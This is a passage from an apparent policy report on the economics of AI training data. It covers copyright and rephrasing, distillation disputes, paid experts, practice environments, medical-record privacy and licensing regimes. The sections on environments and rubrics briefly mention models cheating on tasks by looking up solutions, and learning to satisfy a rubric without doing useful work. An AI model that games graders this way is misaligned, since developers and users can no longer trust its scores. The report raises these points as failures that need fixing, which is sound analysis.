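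**Faster training.** Kang et al. and Niklaus et al. both found that mixing rephrased text into the training data improved results even when the original web text was freely available, so a developer with no legal restrictions would still have a reason to use it. But rephrasing starts from existing text, so it can't replace a page that the developer isn't allowed to copy.

*K2-Horizon* says the team generated text partly to add content that natural data lacks, such as explicit reasoning. Nearly 17% of the corpus consists of worked attempts at solving problems. Publishers couldn't have licensed text like this in such quantities, because hardly anyone had written it.

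Price matters more for reasoning than for news. A developer could pay people to write out their working, but even at Kandpal and Raffel's very low rate of $3.85 an hour, K2's maths solutions alone would have cost about $2 billion. Labour costs therefore give developers a strong reason to generate text, whatever publishers charge for their archives.

Several kinds of evidence could separate these causes:

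- **Subject.** If legal pressure were the main cause, developers should generate the most text in areas where owners often refuse or charge, such as news and medicine. K2's generated text is mostly maths, code, planning and argument.
- **Timing.** A developer that stopped generating news text after signing a news licence would be good evidence that the two are substitutes. So would a sudden increase after a court ruling or a wave of opt-outs.
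- **Country.** Developers in Japan, where the law is permissive, could be compared with European developers that have similar budgets and train on similar languages.
- **Internal tests.** A developer could measure how much generated text it would choose with and without access to the closed sources.

Frontier developers publish little about their use of generated text. Published work from open projects suggests that legal restrictions are a minor reason for using it in general pretraining data. They may matter much more to a team that has committed to open licences, or to a company whose lawyers have ruled out a particular source.

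### Whether rephrasing removes the copyright problem

A developer has to copy an article before a model can rephrase it, and that copy needs a legal basis just like a copy made for training. In the EU, an owner's opt-out from text and data mining would presumably cover this copy too. Rephrasing an article downloaded from a pirate site doesn't make the download lawful.

The rephrased version may also infringe. Copyright owners control adaptations of their work, called derivative works in US law, as well as exact copies. Terms.Law's *Using AI To Reproduce Content* (2025) points out that a paraphrase can still be a derivative work if it changes the words but keeps the ideas and often the structure. A text that takes only the facts is much safer. A court found that Ross had infringed even though its training memos had turned Westlaw's headnotes into questions.

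Rephrasing may nevertheless lower a developer's legal risk. A model that has never seen an article's original wording is less likely to reproduce it, which would weaken claims like the one The New York Times has made against OpenAI. But LexBlog notes that a model trained on synthetic data can still produce text similar to a protected work, and the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins' *Synthetic Data in AI Model Training* lists infringement among the remaining risks.

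Rephrasing can also make copying harder to detect. Copyright owners sometimes test whether a model predicts their text unusually well, because that would suggest it trained on the text. *Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training* reports that this signal disappears if the model trained only on reworded versions, and proposes a way to recover it. Newton-Rex calls synthetic data "a legitimately helpful way to augment your dataset" but says that its effect is partly "copyright laundering". Both descriptions can fit the same dataset, depending on where the original text came from.

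Training one model on another's output makes the legal position even less certain. If a teacher model is trained on pirated books and a student model is trained on the teacher's answers, the student's developer has never copied the books. Whether that developer could be liable probably depends on how closely the answers follow the books' wording.

### The disputes over distillation

US copyright law requires a human author, so an AI company probably has no copyright in its chatbot's answers. Companies therefore rely on contracts to stop customers from training rival models on those answers. A contract binds only those who agreed to it, and someone who finds the answers on a public website may not have agreed to one.

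In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said this broke its terms of service and regional restrictions. It also argued that distillation lets competitors acquire abilities much faster and more cheaply than they could develop them independently, and that the resulting models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

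In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six companies of distillation, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three Anthropic had named. Their joint advisory describes distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy and says that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. At the end of the month, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reported an attempt to extract its models' "protected reasoning", the internal working that OpenAI leaves out of final answers. Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI blamed Moonshot.

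China has objected to the American response. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models. Anthropic and OpenAI also have their own interests at stake, since they compete with the companies they accuse.

Anthropic and the agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique. The dispute is about permission. The American companies can be accused of inconsistency because they trained on text without its owners' agreement and now object when others train on their models' text. They can answer that their customers accepted a contract and that the accused companies used false accounts, whereas most websites had no such agreement with a crawler. That answer is weaker where a site's terms or robots.txt file prohibited the copying.

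The reported quantities suggest that this kind of distillation could replace many expert-written examples, but not a web crawl. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, which is only a guess, they would total 16 billion tokens. That is about a thousandth of K2's pretraining corpus, but about a third of the 45 billion tokens that one estimate gives for post-training.

The terms are hard to enforce. Martindale notes that companies may be able to stop direct attacks fairly easily, but that rivals could still buy conversations from third parties. A developer can also avoid the dispute by using open-weight teachers, as the K2 team did with GPT-OSS and Qwen3, although some open-weight models have conditions too. Meta's licence for recent Llama models, for example, requires anyone who distributes a model trained on Llama's outputs to include "Llama" in that model's name. The K2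 team removed the outputs of Llama and an older Qwen model from the public datasets it used, but gives no reason.

A company can distil its own strong model without anyone's permission, and Anthropic says frontier developers routinely do this to make smaller, cheaper versions. Terms that restrict how outputs are used therefore mainly affect companies that don't yet have a strong model of their own.

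## Paying for expert work and practice environments

Developers pay people to write, grade and demonstrate work. They also buy practice environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model attempts a task and a program usually scores the result. They pay for these because a model can't learn from generated text how a particular company deals with a late delivery, and because a developer that already has the best model has no stronger one to distil.

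### What developers commission

The simplest expert work to buy is a problem with its solution. An accountant might invent a client and the client's receipts, then fill in the correct tax return. Other experts grade a model's answers and explain its mistakes. If a question has no single right answer, an expert can write a rubric, which lists what a good answer contains and how many points each item is worth. A rubric for a legal memo might award three points for the correct filing deadline and deduct five for an invented precedent. A model can then use the rubric to grade thousands of attempts.

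Developers also want to see how people work, because finished documents rarely show the steps. *Researchers Record Their Work So AI Can Do Their Jobs* (Drew) describes this practice within AI research. OOAK, a Paris startup, licenses records of past work, including emails, chats, documents and code, from companies with 50 to 500 employees and turns them into practice environments (Dina, 2026, *Paris startup OOAK passes a $100m revenue run rate*). If a task involves an inventory order, for example, the records can show whether the goods reached the warehouse.

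Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and environment startups for the research organisation Epoch AI. They define an environment as the actions a model can take plus the files or software those actions affect. A task adds an instruction and a grader, which is usually a program or another model. The model attempts each task many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that scored well. One replica of a spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks.

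### Building an environment

Code is the easiest case, because developers can automate nearly all the work. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, explain how the researchers behind SWE-rebench, a public collection of programming tasks, built it from GitHub, a site where programmers share code:

1. They started with 450,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program, from about 30,000 projects with permissive licences.
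2. They kept only changes that the project had accepted, that came with a clear description of the problem and that added or altered tests.
3. A language model read each project's files and wrote instructions for installing it in a container, an isolated system that a developer can reset after every attempt.
4. They ran the tests before and after the programmer's fix. At least one had to fail before the fix, all the failing ones had to pass after it, and the fix could not break any others.

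Just under 5% of the pull requests were kept, which left 21,336 tasks. In training, a model gets the project as it was before the fix and the description of the problem. It edits the code, and the tests determine whether it succeeded. At the prices environment companies charge, a developer would pay roughly $4 million to $43 million for the same number of tasks.

Developers can get more tasks by planting bugs in working programs. They can also buy code that isn't on the public web. Kourabi and Patel believe that some failed startups have found buyers purely because their private code can become practice environments.

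An office environment costs more, because someone has to build the software first. A replica of a website costs about $20,000, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees put a high-quality copy of a complex product such as the messaging app Slack at around $300,000. People then have to write the tasks, at $200 to $2,000 each. An environment with a $20,000 replica and 100 tasks at $1,000 each costs $120,000, most of it for the tasks. Mechanize, a company that sells environments, estimates that a developer then spends about $2,400 on computing per task, which would add $240,000 for the 100 tasks.

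A faulty task can therefore waste more money than it cost. Some tasks let the model cheat, for instance by looking up the solution or reading a later version of the project that contains the fix. Others are so hard that every attempt fails, or so easy that every attempt succeeds, and the model learns nothing from either. Several interviewees wanted a model to succeed at least 2 to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. They thought supervising experts was harder than finding them, partly because contractors may secretly have a chatbot do the work.

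### Pay, prices and revenue

Advertised pay varies widely, even within a field. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports the top rate in the table below. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares the median rates that platforms advertised to US residents in early December 2026. Neither source shows how many hours of work people get.

| Purchase | Price | Source |
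|---|---:|---|
| An hour of a civil rights lawyer's time | $400 | PYMNTS |
| An hour of work in law, medicine or finance | $24–300, depending on the platform | AITraining.jobs |
| One task | $200–2,000, rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Replica of a website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| Replica of a complex application | About $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| One company's work records | $50,000–1 million | Dina |

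The last figure is what OOAK pays the company that supplies the records, so AI developers presumably pay more for the finished environments. Exclusive rights to an environment cost four to five times as much as shared ones.

ForkLog reports figures from Labelbox, another supplier of experts, showing that about 20% of contractors earn more than $90 an hour and nearly 10% earn more than $120. Even $90 is over 20 times the hourly rate in Kandpal and Raffel's estimate.

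The best revenue figures are for Mercor, which recruits experts for AI developers. It took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and paid about two thirds of its revenue to contractors. These figures come from a financial document obtained by the news site The Information and summarised by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Mercor's announcement of its latest funding round, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), reports a $20 billion valuation and a network of more than five million experts, but no revenue. Mercor also bought Deeptune this year, a startup that had recreated hundreds of business applications for models to practise on.

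Kourabi and Patel estimated in January 2026 that Surge AI, a competitor, was earning close to $1 billion a year. OOAK says its annualised revenue has passed $100 million, based on its average monthly revenue over two months.

Reports of developers' budgets are less consistent. ForkLog reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and environments in 2025 and $8 billion in 2030. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) puts OpenAI's 2025 spending at $34 billion, so the planned $1 billion would be about 3% of it. In an earlier forecast, described in PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*, OpenAI put the cost of training data at $500 million for the year and expected it to fall afterwards.

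In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. In *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, the investor Wing estimated that Anthropic was spending tens of millions a year and expected developers' total spending to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even fivefold growth from $90 million would bring Anthropic's spending to only $450 million. Wing counted only suppliers of coding and computer-use environments, which may explain part of the gap, and Anthropic may also spend less than it discussed. For comparison, Epoch AI puts Anthropic's total expenses in 2025 at about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training models.

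Developers of general-purpose models supplied about 91% of Mercor's revenue, or roughly $560 million in six months. OpenAI reportedly pays News Corp $50 million a year and, according to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, pays the magazine publisher Dotdash Meredith $16 million a year. Mercor's total revenue for the half-year was almost as much as the $677.3 million in content deals that Jia and colleagues counted, some of which is spread over several years. Their count leaves out deals without a published price, and some of Mercor's revenue comes from evaluating models. Even so, the size of the gap suggests that leading developers now spend considerably more on new expert work than on licences for existing text.

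### Why checkable tasks get more practice

The price of practice could influence which skills a model acquires. Suppose a developer wants a model to attempt a legal question 64 times and pays a lawyer $400 an hour to grade the answers. If each answer takes 15 minutes to grade, grading costs $6,400, and the developer has to pay again whenever the model practises the question. A computer can test 64 attempts at a programming task for very little money, so the same budget buys far more practice in programming than in law.

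Programming and mathematics also face fewer legal obstacles. SWE-rebench's projects have permissive licences, and nobody owns mathematical facts. A law firm may be unable to sell its files at any price because they contain confidential information about its clients. If developers respond to these costs and legal obstacles, models should improve fastest at tasks that a program can check and more slowly at tasks where practice requires expert judgement or private records.

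With a rubric, the lawyer's time no longer makes practice prohibitively expensive. If the lawyer spends two hours writing one, it costs $800, which is within the usual price range for a task, and a model can then use it to grade all 64 answers and any later ones. However, the model being trained may learn to satisfy the rubric without writing a useful memo, so someone has to look for such failures and revise the rubric.

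Some evidence suggests that buying practice environments changes what models can do. Kourabi and Patel think that Surge sold environments to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai, and that these environments played a large part in the improvement of Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. They also attribute models' better slides and spreadsheets directly to this kind of training. But they infer the effect from purchases and product announcements, and nobody has published a comparison of the same model trained with and without the environments.

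### Comparing the argument with current results

Mathematics fits the argument well. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

Hobbyists now use AI to rebuild the source code of commercial games from the finished programs, work that once took volunteer teams years. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that the task suits AI agents because software can compare the result with the original game.

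Results on paid freelance work are weaker but improving quickly. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and video. People judge whether a client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as a professional's. At first, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

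The best model still falls short on most projects, which is consistent with the argument. But its success rate is more than 16 times the best from 13 months earlier, even though no program can check whether a client will like an animation. Either skills from tasks that a program can check carry over to this work, or developers have found ways to train on it despite the cost. Both would mean that expensive grading slows progress without preventing it.

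The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a mathematician needs only one attempt at a proof to succeed, while a freelancer has to satisfy each client. Automatic checking also helps after training. A model working in Lean can keep revising a proof until it passes the automatic check, but no such check exists for a kitchen design. Models could therefore be better at mathematics than at design even if developers had spent the same amount on practice in both.

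Customer demand could also explain why software is ahead. Programmers buy a lot of AI, so AI developers would want their models to get better at coding even if practice were expensive. Developers evidently consider what a skill is worth as well as what practice costs. Maths answers are very cheap to check, yet some of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought interest in maths tasks might be shrinking, partly because the skills transfer less well to other work. They saw strong growth in office tasks such as updating customer records and making slides, which need costlier environments but which companies will pay for.

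Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* also supports this explanation. It counts an occupation as covered if public tests of AI agents include at least five questions on one of its tasks. The tests cover 29 of 36 computing and mathematical occupations, 5 of 7 legal ones, and 33 of 48 in business and finance, but only 12 of 89 occupations for healthcare practitioners. Lawyers are expensive and a program can't easily check their work, so low cost can't be the main reason for testing models on law. However, the map counts tests rather than training data, and Mercor sells both.

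A task's difficulty also affects how well a model does it. A freelance project may take days, involve several kinds of file and depend on a client's vague wishes. A model could fail because it can't judge how a video looks, however much practice its developer buys. To separate difficulty from cost, a developer could choose two office skills at which a model is equally bad, buy the same number of good tasks for each and see whether both improve equally. If they did, the price of practice would explain any remaining differences better than difficulty would.

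AI companies also employ many programmers and mathematicians, who can write and check tasks in their own fields without outside help. The companies are much less likely to have a nurse or a tax accountant on the research team.

On current evidence, models probably improved first at software and mathematics partly because work in those fields is cheap to check. The cost of checking is a poor guide to how good models can become at other work, because developers can pay for more expensive practice once they expect customers to want the result.

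### Medical records under privacy law

Medical records are harder to obtain than most office data because the person they describe usually isn't the one selling them. They are useful because they show what doctors knew about a patient each day and what happened next, whereas medical textbooks and websites describe how an illness usually develops.

That means a record could provide automatic checks. A developer can show a model the notes from a hospital stay, hide what came later and ask whether the patient returned within 30 days. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) did this at NYU Langone Health in New York, in *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*. They trained a small language model on notes about 387,144 patients, then taught it to predict readmissions. Given one patient who came back and one who didn't, it ranked the first as the higher risk about 79%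 of the time. Privacy law can therefore keep developers from getting the answers to practice questions as well as the text. These answers are an imperfect check on treatment, since a patient may recover despite poor care.

In the United States, the privacy rule under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, generally forbids a hospital from selling identifiable records without each patient's authorisation. The rule doesn't apply to de-identified records, so a hospital can sell those without asking patients. It can de-identify records by removing 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers and all dates more precise than the year, or by having a qualified expert determine that the risk of identifying anyone is very small.

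The first method is simpler but can make records much less useful. Removing exact dates can hide whether a fever began two days or two months after an operation. An expert may instead approve shifting all of a patient's dates by the same random number of days, which preserves the intervals. Doctors' notes are harder to clean, because a sentence about an unusual accident or a local politician's wife can identify someone without naming them. Much of the cost therefore comes from checking the text. OOAK's staff similarly have to remove identifying details after its software replaces people's names.

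**Buying de-identified records** is the most direct route for a commercial developer. Tempus sells its patient and genomic data in this way.

A developer can also work with a hospital. The University of Chicago gave Google patient records for research on predicting medical outcomes. The university had removed names but kept dates and some free-text notes. A patient, Matt Dinerstein, sued, arguing that Google could identify people by combining the records with its own data. A federal appeals court ended the case in 2023 because he had not shown that he was harmed. The ruling didn't establish that sharing such records is always lawful, so a hospital's lawyers may still insist on removing the dates or keeping the data on the hospital's own computers.

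Researchers can get medical records more cheaply. MIMIC-IV contains de-identified records of hundreds of thousands of patients at a Boston hospital. Anyone who completes a training course and signs an agreement can apply to use it. The licence permits only scientific research and forbids sharing the records, so a company can't simply add them to the training data for a commercial chatbot.

European law is stricter about what counts as anonymous. Replacing a name with a code generally isn't enough if the developer can reasonably link the code back to the person, and health data gets special protection under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. From March 2029, a newer law, the European Health Data Space, will let developers apply for permits to train algorithms on health records inside secure computing systems, and patients will be able to opt out. Only anonymous results may leave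 those systems. Developers could find it hard to show that a large model qualifies, because the EU's data protection authorities have said that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous.

Developers can train models on invented patient records instead of real ones. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies are teaching models to use health records software made by Cerner. In a replica of such software filled with invented patients, a model can practise finding a test result or ordering a prescription without revealing anyone's medical history. Developers can pay doctors by the hour to write the cases and grading rubrics. Such practice is probably good enough for learning the software, but it is much less useful for learning which patients deteriorate unexpectedly, because the invented patients develop only the complications the doctors thought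 of.

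## Judging who can afford the data

Data costs concentrate a market only if they burden some developers more than others. Large companies can spread the price of a licence over more revenue and buy exclusive rights that shut rivals out. Established developers keep the models and archives they made before owners objected. A few companies own a search engine or social network that supplies data nobody else can get. These advantages are all plausible, but the evidence for them is uneven.

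### Spreading a licence over revenue

A flat licence fee stays the same however many people use the model. OpenAI reportedly pays News Corp $50 million a year. At that price, one licence would cost half the revenue of a startup that brings in $100 million a year, but less than 0.1% of the revenue of a company that brings in $68 billion.

The economist Christian Peukert made this argument in November 2025 in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication on competition. He adds that companies need specialised staff to negotiate, audit and integrate a licence, which costs a small company nearly as much as a large one. Among sellers, only the biggest publishers can manage such contracts, so he expects both markets to end up with fewer companies. He argues from incentives and doesn't measure how many developers licensing has kept out.

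But sellers can charge different customers different prices. Supplying another copy costs a publisher almost nothing, so it gains by charging less to small customers that wouldn't otherwise pay. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) reports about 280 content licensing deals by April 2026, and the buyers include fairly small companies such as Perplexity, Suno and Udio. This is weak evidence against Peukert's prediction, because Suno and Udio signed after record companies had sued them, and the number of deals doesn't show whether small buyers got terms as good as OpenAI's.

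### What $1.5 billion means to different developers

Anthropic's settlement with authors is the largest known payment over training data, so it is a useful test of who can afford the data. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. The table compares the settlement with these figures and with two publicly funded European projects, converting euros at an assumed rate of $1.15. OpenEuroLLM is a consortium building models for Europe's official languages, and HPLT cleaned web archives for use as training data.

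| Measure | Amount | Size of the settlement in comparison |
|---|---:|---:|
| Anthropic's future spending commitments | $895 billion | 0.2% |
| Anthropic's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | 9% |
| Anthropic's revenue, third quarter of 2025 | $1.4 billion | 107% |
| OpenEuroLLM's announced total budget | €37.4 million | About 35 times |
| HPLT's budget for cleaning web data | €6 million | Over 200 times |

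When Anthropic agreed to the settlement in September 2025, the amount exceeded a quarter's revenue. A year later, the company earned that much in about eight days. Investors evidently expected this kind of growth, and a developer without such prospects could not have raised money on that basis.

The settlement was compensation for piracy, so it overstates what the books would have cost to obtain lawfully. At HarperCollins's rate of $5,000 a title, OpenEuroLLM's entire budget would license about 8,600 books, less than 2% of the number in the settlement. But if buying and scanning a printed copy costs $20, which is only a guess, all 482,460 would cost less than $10 million, which a public project could just about raise. Whether courts allow buying and scanning may therefore matter more to small developers than what publishers charge for a licence.

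### How public developers manage

*Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union* (Drabczyk and Tarkowski, 2026) reports eight interviews with people working on European open-source AI, most of it publicly funded. The publisher, the think tank Open Future, favours wider reuse of data, and the interviewees would benefit from looser rules, but they describe their difficulties in useful detail.

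OpenEuroLLM has no money for licences or even for running its own crawler, so it relies on web archives that others have collected. For most of its languages it needed another 100 billion words each, which it got by machine-translating English web text. Other teams obtained text in ways that don't need much cash. The Slovenian project GAMS negotiated for two years with the country's National Library and got access to its digitised collection in June 2026. It also received the Slovenian Press Agency's articles in exchange for technical support. GPT-NL promised Dutch publishers a share of its revenue, in proportion to how much text each supplied and how much of it the project used. The Polish project PLLUM needed a dedicated team just to approach publishers and agree contracts.

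The interviewees complained more about legal uncertainty than about prices. Some public funding requires models that businesses can use, and several teams concluded that this takes them outside the EU's research exception, which rightsholders cannot opt out of. The Soofi team began under that exception and later switched to the general one. The OpenEuroLLM team thinks the research exception covers its work but respects opt-outs anyway. Drabczyk and Tarkowski believe the law already lets research organisations release models openly, and they want legislators to say so explicitly.

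Respecting opt-outs can be expensive. One interviewee said that searching websites' written terms for refusals would use up a significant part of the project's computing budget. GPT-NL left out Wikipedia because its lawyers couldn't rule out that a share-alike licence would apply to the finished model. A commercial developer faces many of the same questions, but it can hire a legal team once and use the team's answers for every model it trains.

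Drabczyk and Tarkowski didn't test whether any of this made the models worse. The smaller Apertus performed about as well as Meta's Llama despite respecting opt-outs, so a project without money for licences isn't bound to fail. One interviewee was much gloomier about small languages and called OpenEuroLLM "basically doomed for a long time" because it can't get enough national data. The Norwegian experiments partly support that worry, at least for models trained from scratch.

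### Exclusive contracts and refusals

An exclusive contract would do more harm to competition than a high price, because a rival couldn't get the data however much money it raised. Peukert warns that one long contract could tie up decades of news or scientific writing. He adds that volume discounts or early access can have a similar effect without formal exclusivity.

So far there is little sign of this in text. Most known licences are non-exclusive. The closest thing to exclusion is that some newspapers allow OpenAI's crawlers and block all others. A new company can't crawl those sites without a contract, though it could presumably buy one.

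The risk of being refused a license is greater when the data's owner sells a competing product. Thomson Reuters wouldn't license its headnotes to Ross, and a rival with far more money would probably have been refused too. Medical publishers, legal databases and makers of engineering software could also refuse competitors as they build their own AI tools. A startup that wants to serve one profession may need data that its main competitor owns, while the developer of a general chatbot has many other sources.

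Developers can also buy exclusive rights to a practice environment, but a rival can pay to have another one built for the same task without needing anyone's permission.

### Old archives and private sources

Old copies of the ordinary web give established developers only a small head start, because newcomers can use free archives and collections that others have cleaned. The advantage that matters for competition comes from private archives, such as licensed text, users' conversations and books that developers obtained before the lawsuits.

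A careful newcomer can still be at a disadvantage with public archives. OpenEuroLLM's partners went back through old crawls and removed sites that now refuse crawlers, while companies that trained on the same pages years ago kept their models. HPLT produced 50 terabytes of clean text in 200 languages, but legal doubt about sharing it means that other teams may have to repeat the work. In a large company, one team can hand a cleaned archive to the next without that doubt.

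Google has an advantage that is hard to buy, because few publishers can risk blocking its search crawler. In June 2025, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, estimated that Google was sending publishers one visitor for every 18 pages it crawled, compared with one for every 1,500 from OpenAI and one for every 60,000 from Anthropic. If those figures are right, publishers have good reason to treat Google more generously than the other two.

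Owning a unique source of data hasn't been decisive. Anthropic owns neither a search engine nor a social network, yet its models compete with Google's at the frontier. Meta has posts from billions of users and also trained on pirated books, but Llama did not stay in the lead. Such a source may matter more for products that answer questions about current events, because they need fresh pages every day.

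### Data costs beside computing costs

The main reason to doubt that data costs concentrate the market in a few firms is that computing costs much more. Peukert (2025), in *The economics of copyright and AI*, a study for the European Parliament, cites an analysis of older models including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Computing hardware made up 47 to 65% of their development costs, staff 29 to 49% and energy 2 to 6%. The analysis did not list data costs separately.

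The difference has probably grown. The content deals in Jia and colleagues' list that have a stated revenue total $677.3 million, less than 0.1% of Anthropic's spending commitments alone. Expert work costs more but is still a small part of a leading developer's spending. A company that can finance its chips can almost certainly finance its data. Making all text free wouldn't get a company to the frontier if it couldn't afford the chips.

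This argument is strong for companies that train the largest general models but much weaker for others. A startup that adapts an open-weight model avoids most of the computing cost, so specialist data may be its largest expense. A public project may have time on a national supercomputer but no budget for licences, because the two come from different funds. Data costs also come after computing costs, so a comparatively small bill can stop a developer that has spent everything on chips, as legal fees stopped Ross.

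I think data costs have had little influence on which companies lead in general-purpose models. They are more likely to reduce the number of open models in smaller languages and of independent products in fields such as law.

### Five ways to set the terms

Governments can change these costs by changing who needs permission and who sets the price. Proposals mostly fall into five groups.

| Regime | What a developer may train on | What it pays | Likely effect on a newcomer |
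|---|---|---|---|
| Free use | Anything it can lawfully obtain | Nothing for permission | Cheap, but paywalls and blocked crawlers remain |
| Opt-out | Anything whose owner hasn't refused | Nothing for permission, but checking costs money | Loses recent text that incumbents may have licensed |
| Negotiated licences | Only what owners agree to sell | A separate price to each owner | Needs money and lawyers before it has customers |
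| Statutory licence | All works that the law includes | A rate set by a public body | Cheap at first if the rate is a share of revenue |
| Levy | Depends on the other rules | A charge on revenue or products, whatever the training data | Similar to a statutory licence |

According to Jurcys and Fenwick, the White House took the view in March 2026 that training is fair use and asked Congress to leave the question to the courts, while a bipartisan Senate bill would make companies liable for training without owners' explicit consent. Jurcys and Fenwick want AI agents to negotiate on behalf of individual creators. That could make small licences worth negotiating, but they warn that the agents might collude.

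A percentage royalty is better for competition than a flat fee, because a developer with no revenue owes nothing. But free use and statutory licences usually cover only copies the developer can lawfully obtain, so a newspaper could still charge whatever it liked for access to its paywalled archive.

### Peukert's case for a statutory licence

Peukert compares these regimes, apart from a separate levy, in an economic model. He starts with how much people would pay for an AI service:

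*A* = *D* × σᵞ × μᵐ

Here *D* is the stock of existing works, and σ is the share of them that developers may use. The exponent γ sets how harmful gaps in the data are. The ratio μ is the flow of new works divided by the flow needed to replace outdated ones, and it can't exceed 1. The exponent *m* sets how much freshness matters.

Suppose γ is 2 and *m* is 0.5, values chosen only for illustration. If developers can use 90% of existing works and creators produce 80% of the new works needed, the service is worth 0.9² × √0.8, or about 72%, of what it could be.

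Free use lets developers train on everything, so σ is 1, but it pays creators nothing to keep μ up. An opt-out doesn't pay them either, and it lowers σ. Negotiated licences pay for new work but leave σ low, because most owners never sign a contract. With a statutory licence, developers can use everything and pay a share of their revenue into a fund for creators. Peukert's ideal royalty is the lowest one that brings μ back to 1. A higher royalty raises prices for users without improving the service.

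He expects μ to fall because four studies of stock photo platforms found that people contributed about 20% less after their platform let AI companies use its images or introduced AI-generated ones. In one, which he co-wrote, uploads to Unsplash fell after the platform released images for commercial AI training. A royalty would address only lost income, and none of the studies shows whether contributors were reacting to that or to something else, such as resentment.

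With his preferred values, the total annual benefit to users, AI companies and creators, after costs, comes out as follows.

| Regime | Total benefit |
|---|---:|
| Statutory licence | $98.8 billion |
| Negotiated licences, with equal bargaining power | $84.6 billion |
| Free use | $79.8 billion |
| Opt-out | $73.9 billion |

Under Peukert's version of the statutory licence, users receive nearly all of the benefit, $96.7 billion compared with $54.9 billion under negotiated licences. Creators earn about $2.2 billion in royalties, but almost all of that goes to covering the cost of the extra work. They are left with $3 million between them, compared with $32.2 billion under negotiated licences.

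### How far the ranking depends on the assumptions

Peukert says his figures illustrate how the model works and are not policy advice, and he provides an online tool for trying other values. The ranking can change if administering the scheme is expensive or AI companies face little competition, in which case the best royalty may be close to zero, which is nearly the same as free use. The regulator also has less room for error when creative work is expensive to produce. In the model, a royalty that is slightly too high does little harm, but one that is too low directly reduces the supply of new works, so he advises regulators to err on the high side.

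The choice between free use and a statutory licence depends heavily on *m*, which nobody has measured well. If *m* is zero, old text is as good as new, creators' output makes no difference to the service, and free use is better because it avoids royalties and administration. Peukert's most striking evidence for freshness is an experiment in which personalised news recommendations lost their effect within a day and a half without new data on what each reader had clicked. A language model's grammar or knowledge of chemistry surely goes out of date much more slowly. Chatbots do need fresh news for their answers, but some of it is already paid for through display licences.

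The model's estimate of the harm from opt-outs may also be too high. The gap between free use and an opt-out is about 7% of the total benefit, but Fan and colleagues found no clear loss of general ability after removing opted-out sites from a small model's training data. Their experiment didn't measure what users would pay, so it can't settle whether the estimate is too high.

The AI industry's revenue has also grown, which makes a statutory licence easier to fund. Peukert cites an estimate of $7 billion for the US industry's annual revenue, and Anthropic alone now earns more than twice that in a quarter. The $2.2 billion he gives for royalties would be about 3% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate.

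The model is also hard to use for judging market concentration, because Peukert assumes the strength of competition. His results therefore can't show whether a statutory licence would bring in new companies. His ProMarket article recommends such a licence to keep the AI market open, but in the model it works best if the market is already competitive. Both could be true, since a royalty might help newcomers and still raise prices more where few companies compete. A government would need to know which effect is larger, and the model can't be used to work that out.

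### When bargaining goes wrong

Peukert's negotiated licences make creators rich partly because he assumes they have as much bargaining power as AI companies. Dai and colleagues assume nearly the opposite, that a dominant buyer underpays creators. In their model, strong property rights therefore fail even if finding owners and drawing up contracts costs nothing. Individual authors are closer to the situation Dai and colleagues describe than to Peukert's. A company like News Corp, which can sell to several developers or sue them, is probably in between.

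Dai and colleagues also describe a "curse of precision". As a model improves, writers rely on it more and their work becomes more alike. The developer then trains on this more uniform work, and the model gets worse. Unlike ordinary model collapse, this can happen even if the developer keeps buying new work from people. Their proposed intermediary would pay each creator a fixed sum plus an amount that rises with effort, and would pay more for original contributions. That would correct the prices in theory, but measuring originality and effort across millions of works would be extremely hard.

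Paying creators can also increase the chance that AI displaces them, which they might not expect. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform like Shutterstock or Adobe Stock, where customers can buy a picture or have AI generate one. Two creators of different quality supply the pictures, which the platform also uses to train its AI. If a creator leaves, the platform can no longer train on her pictures.

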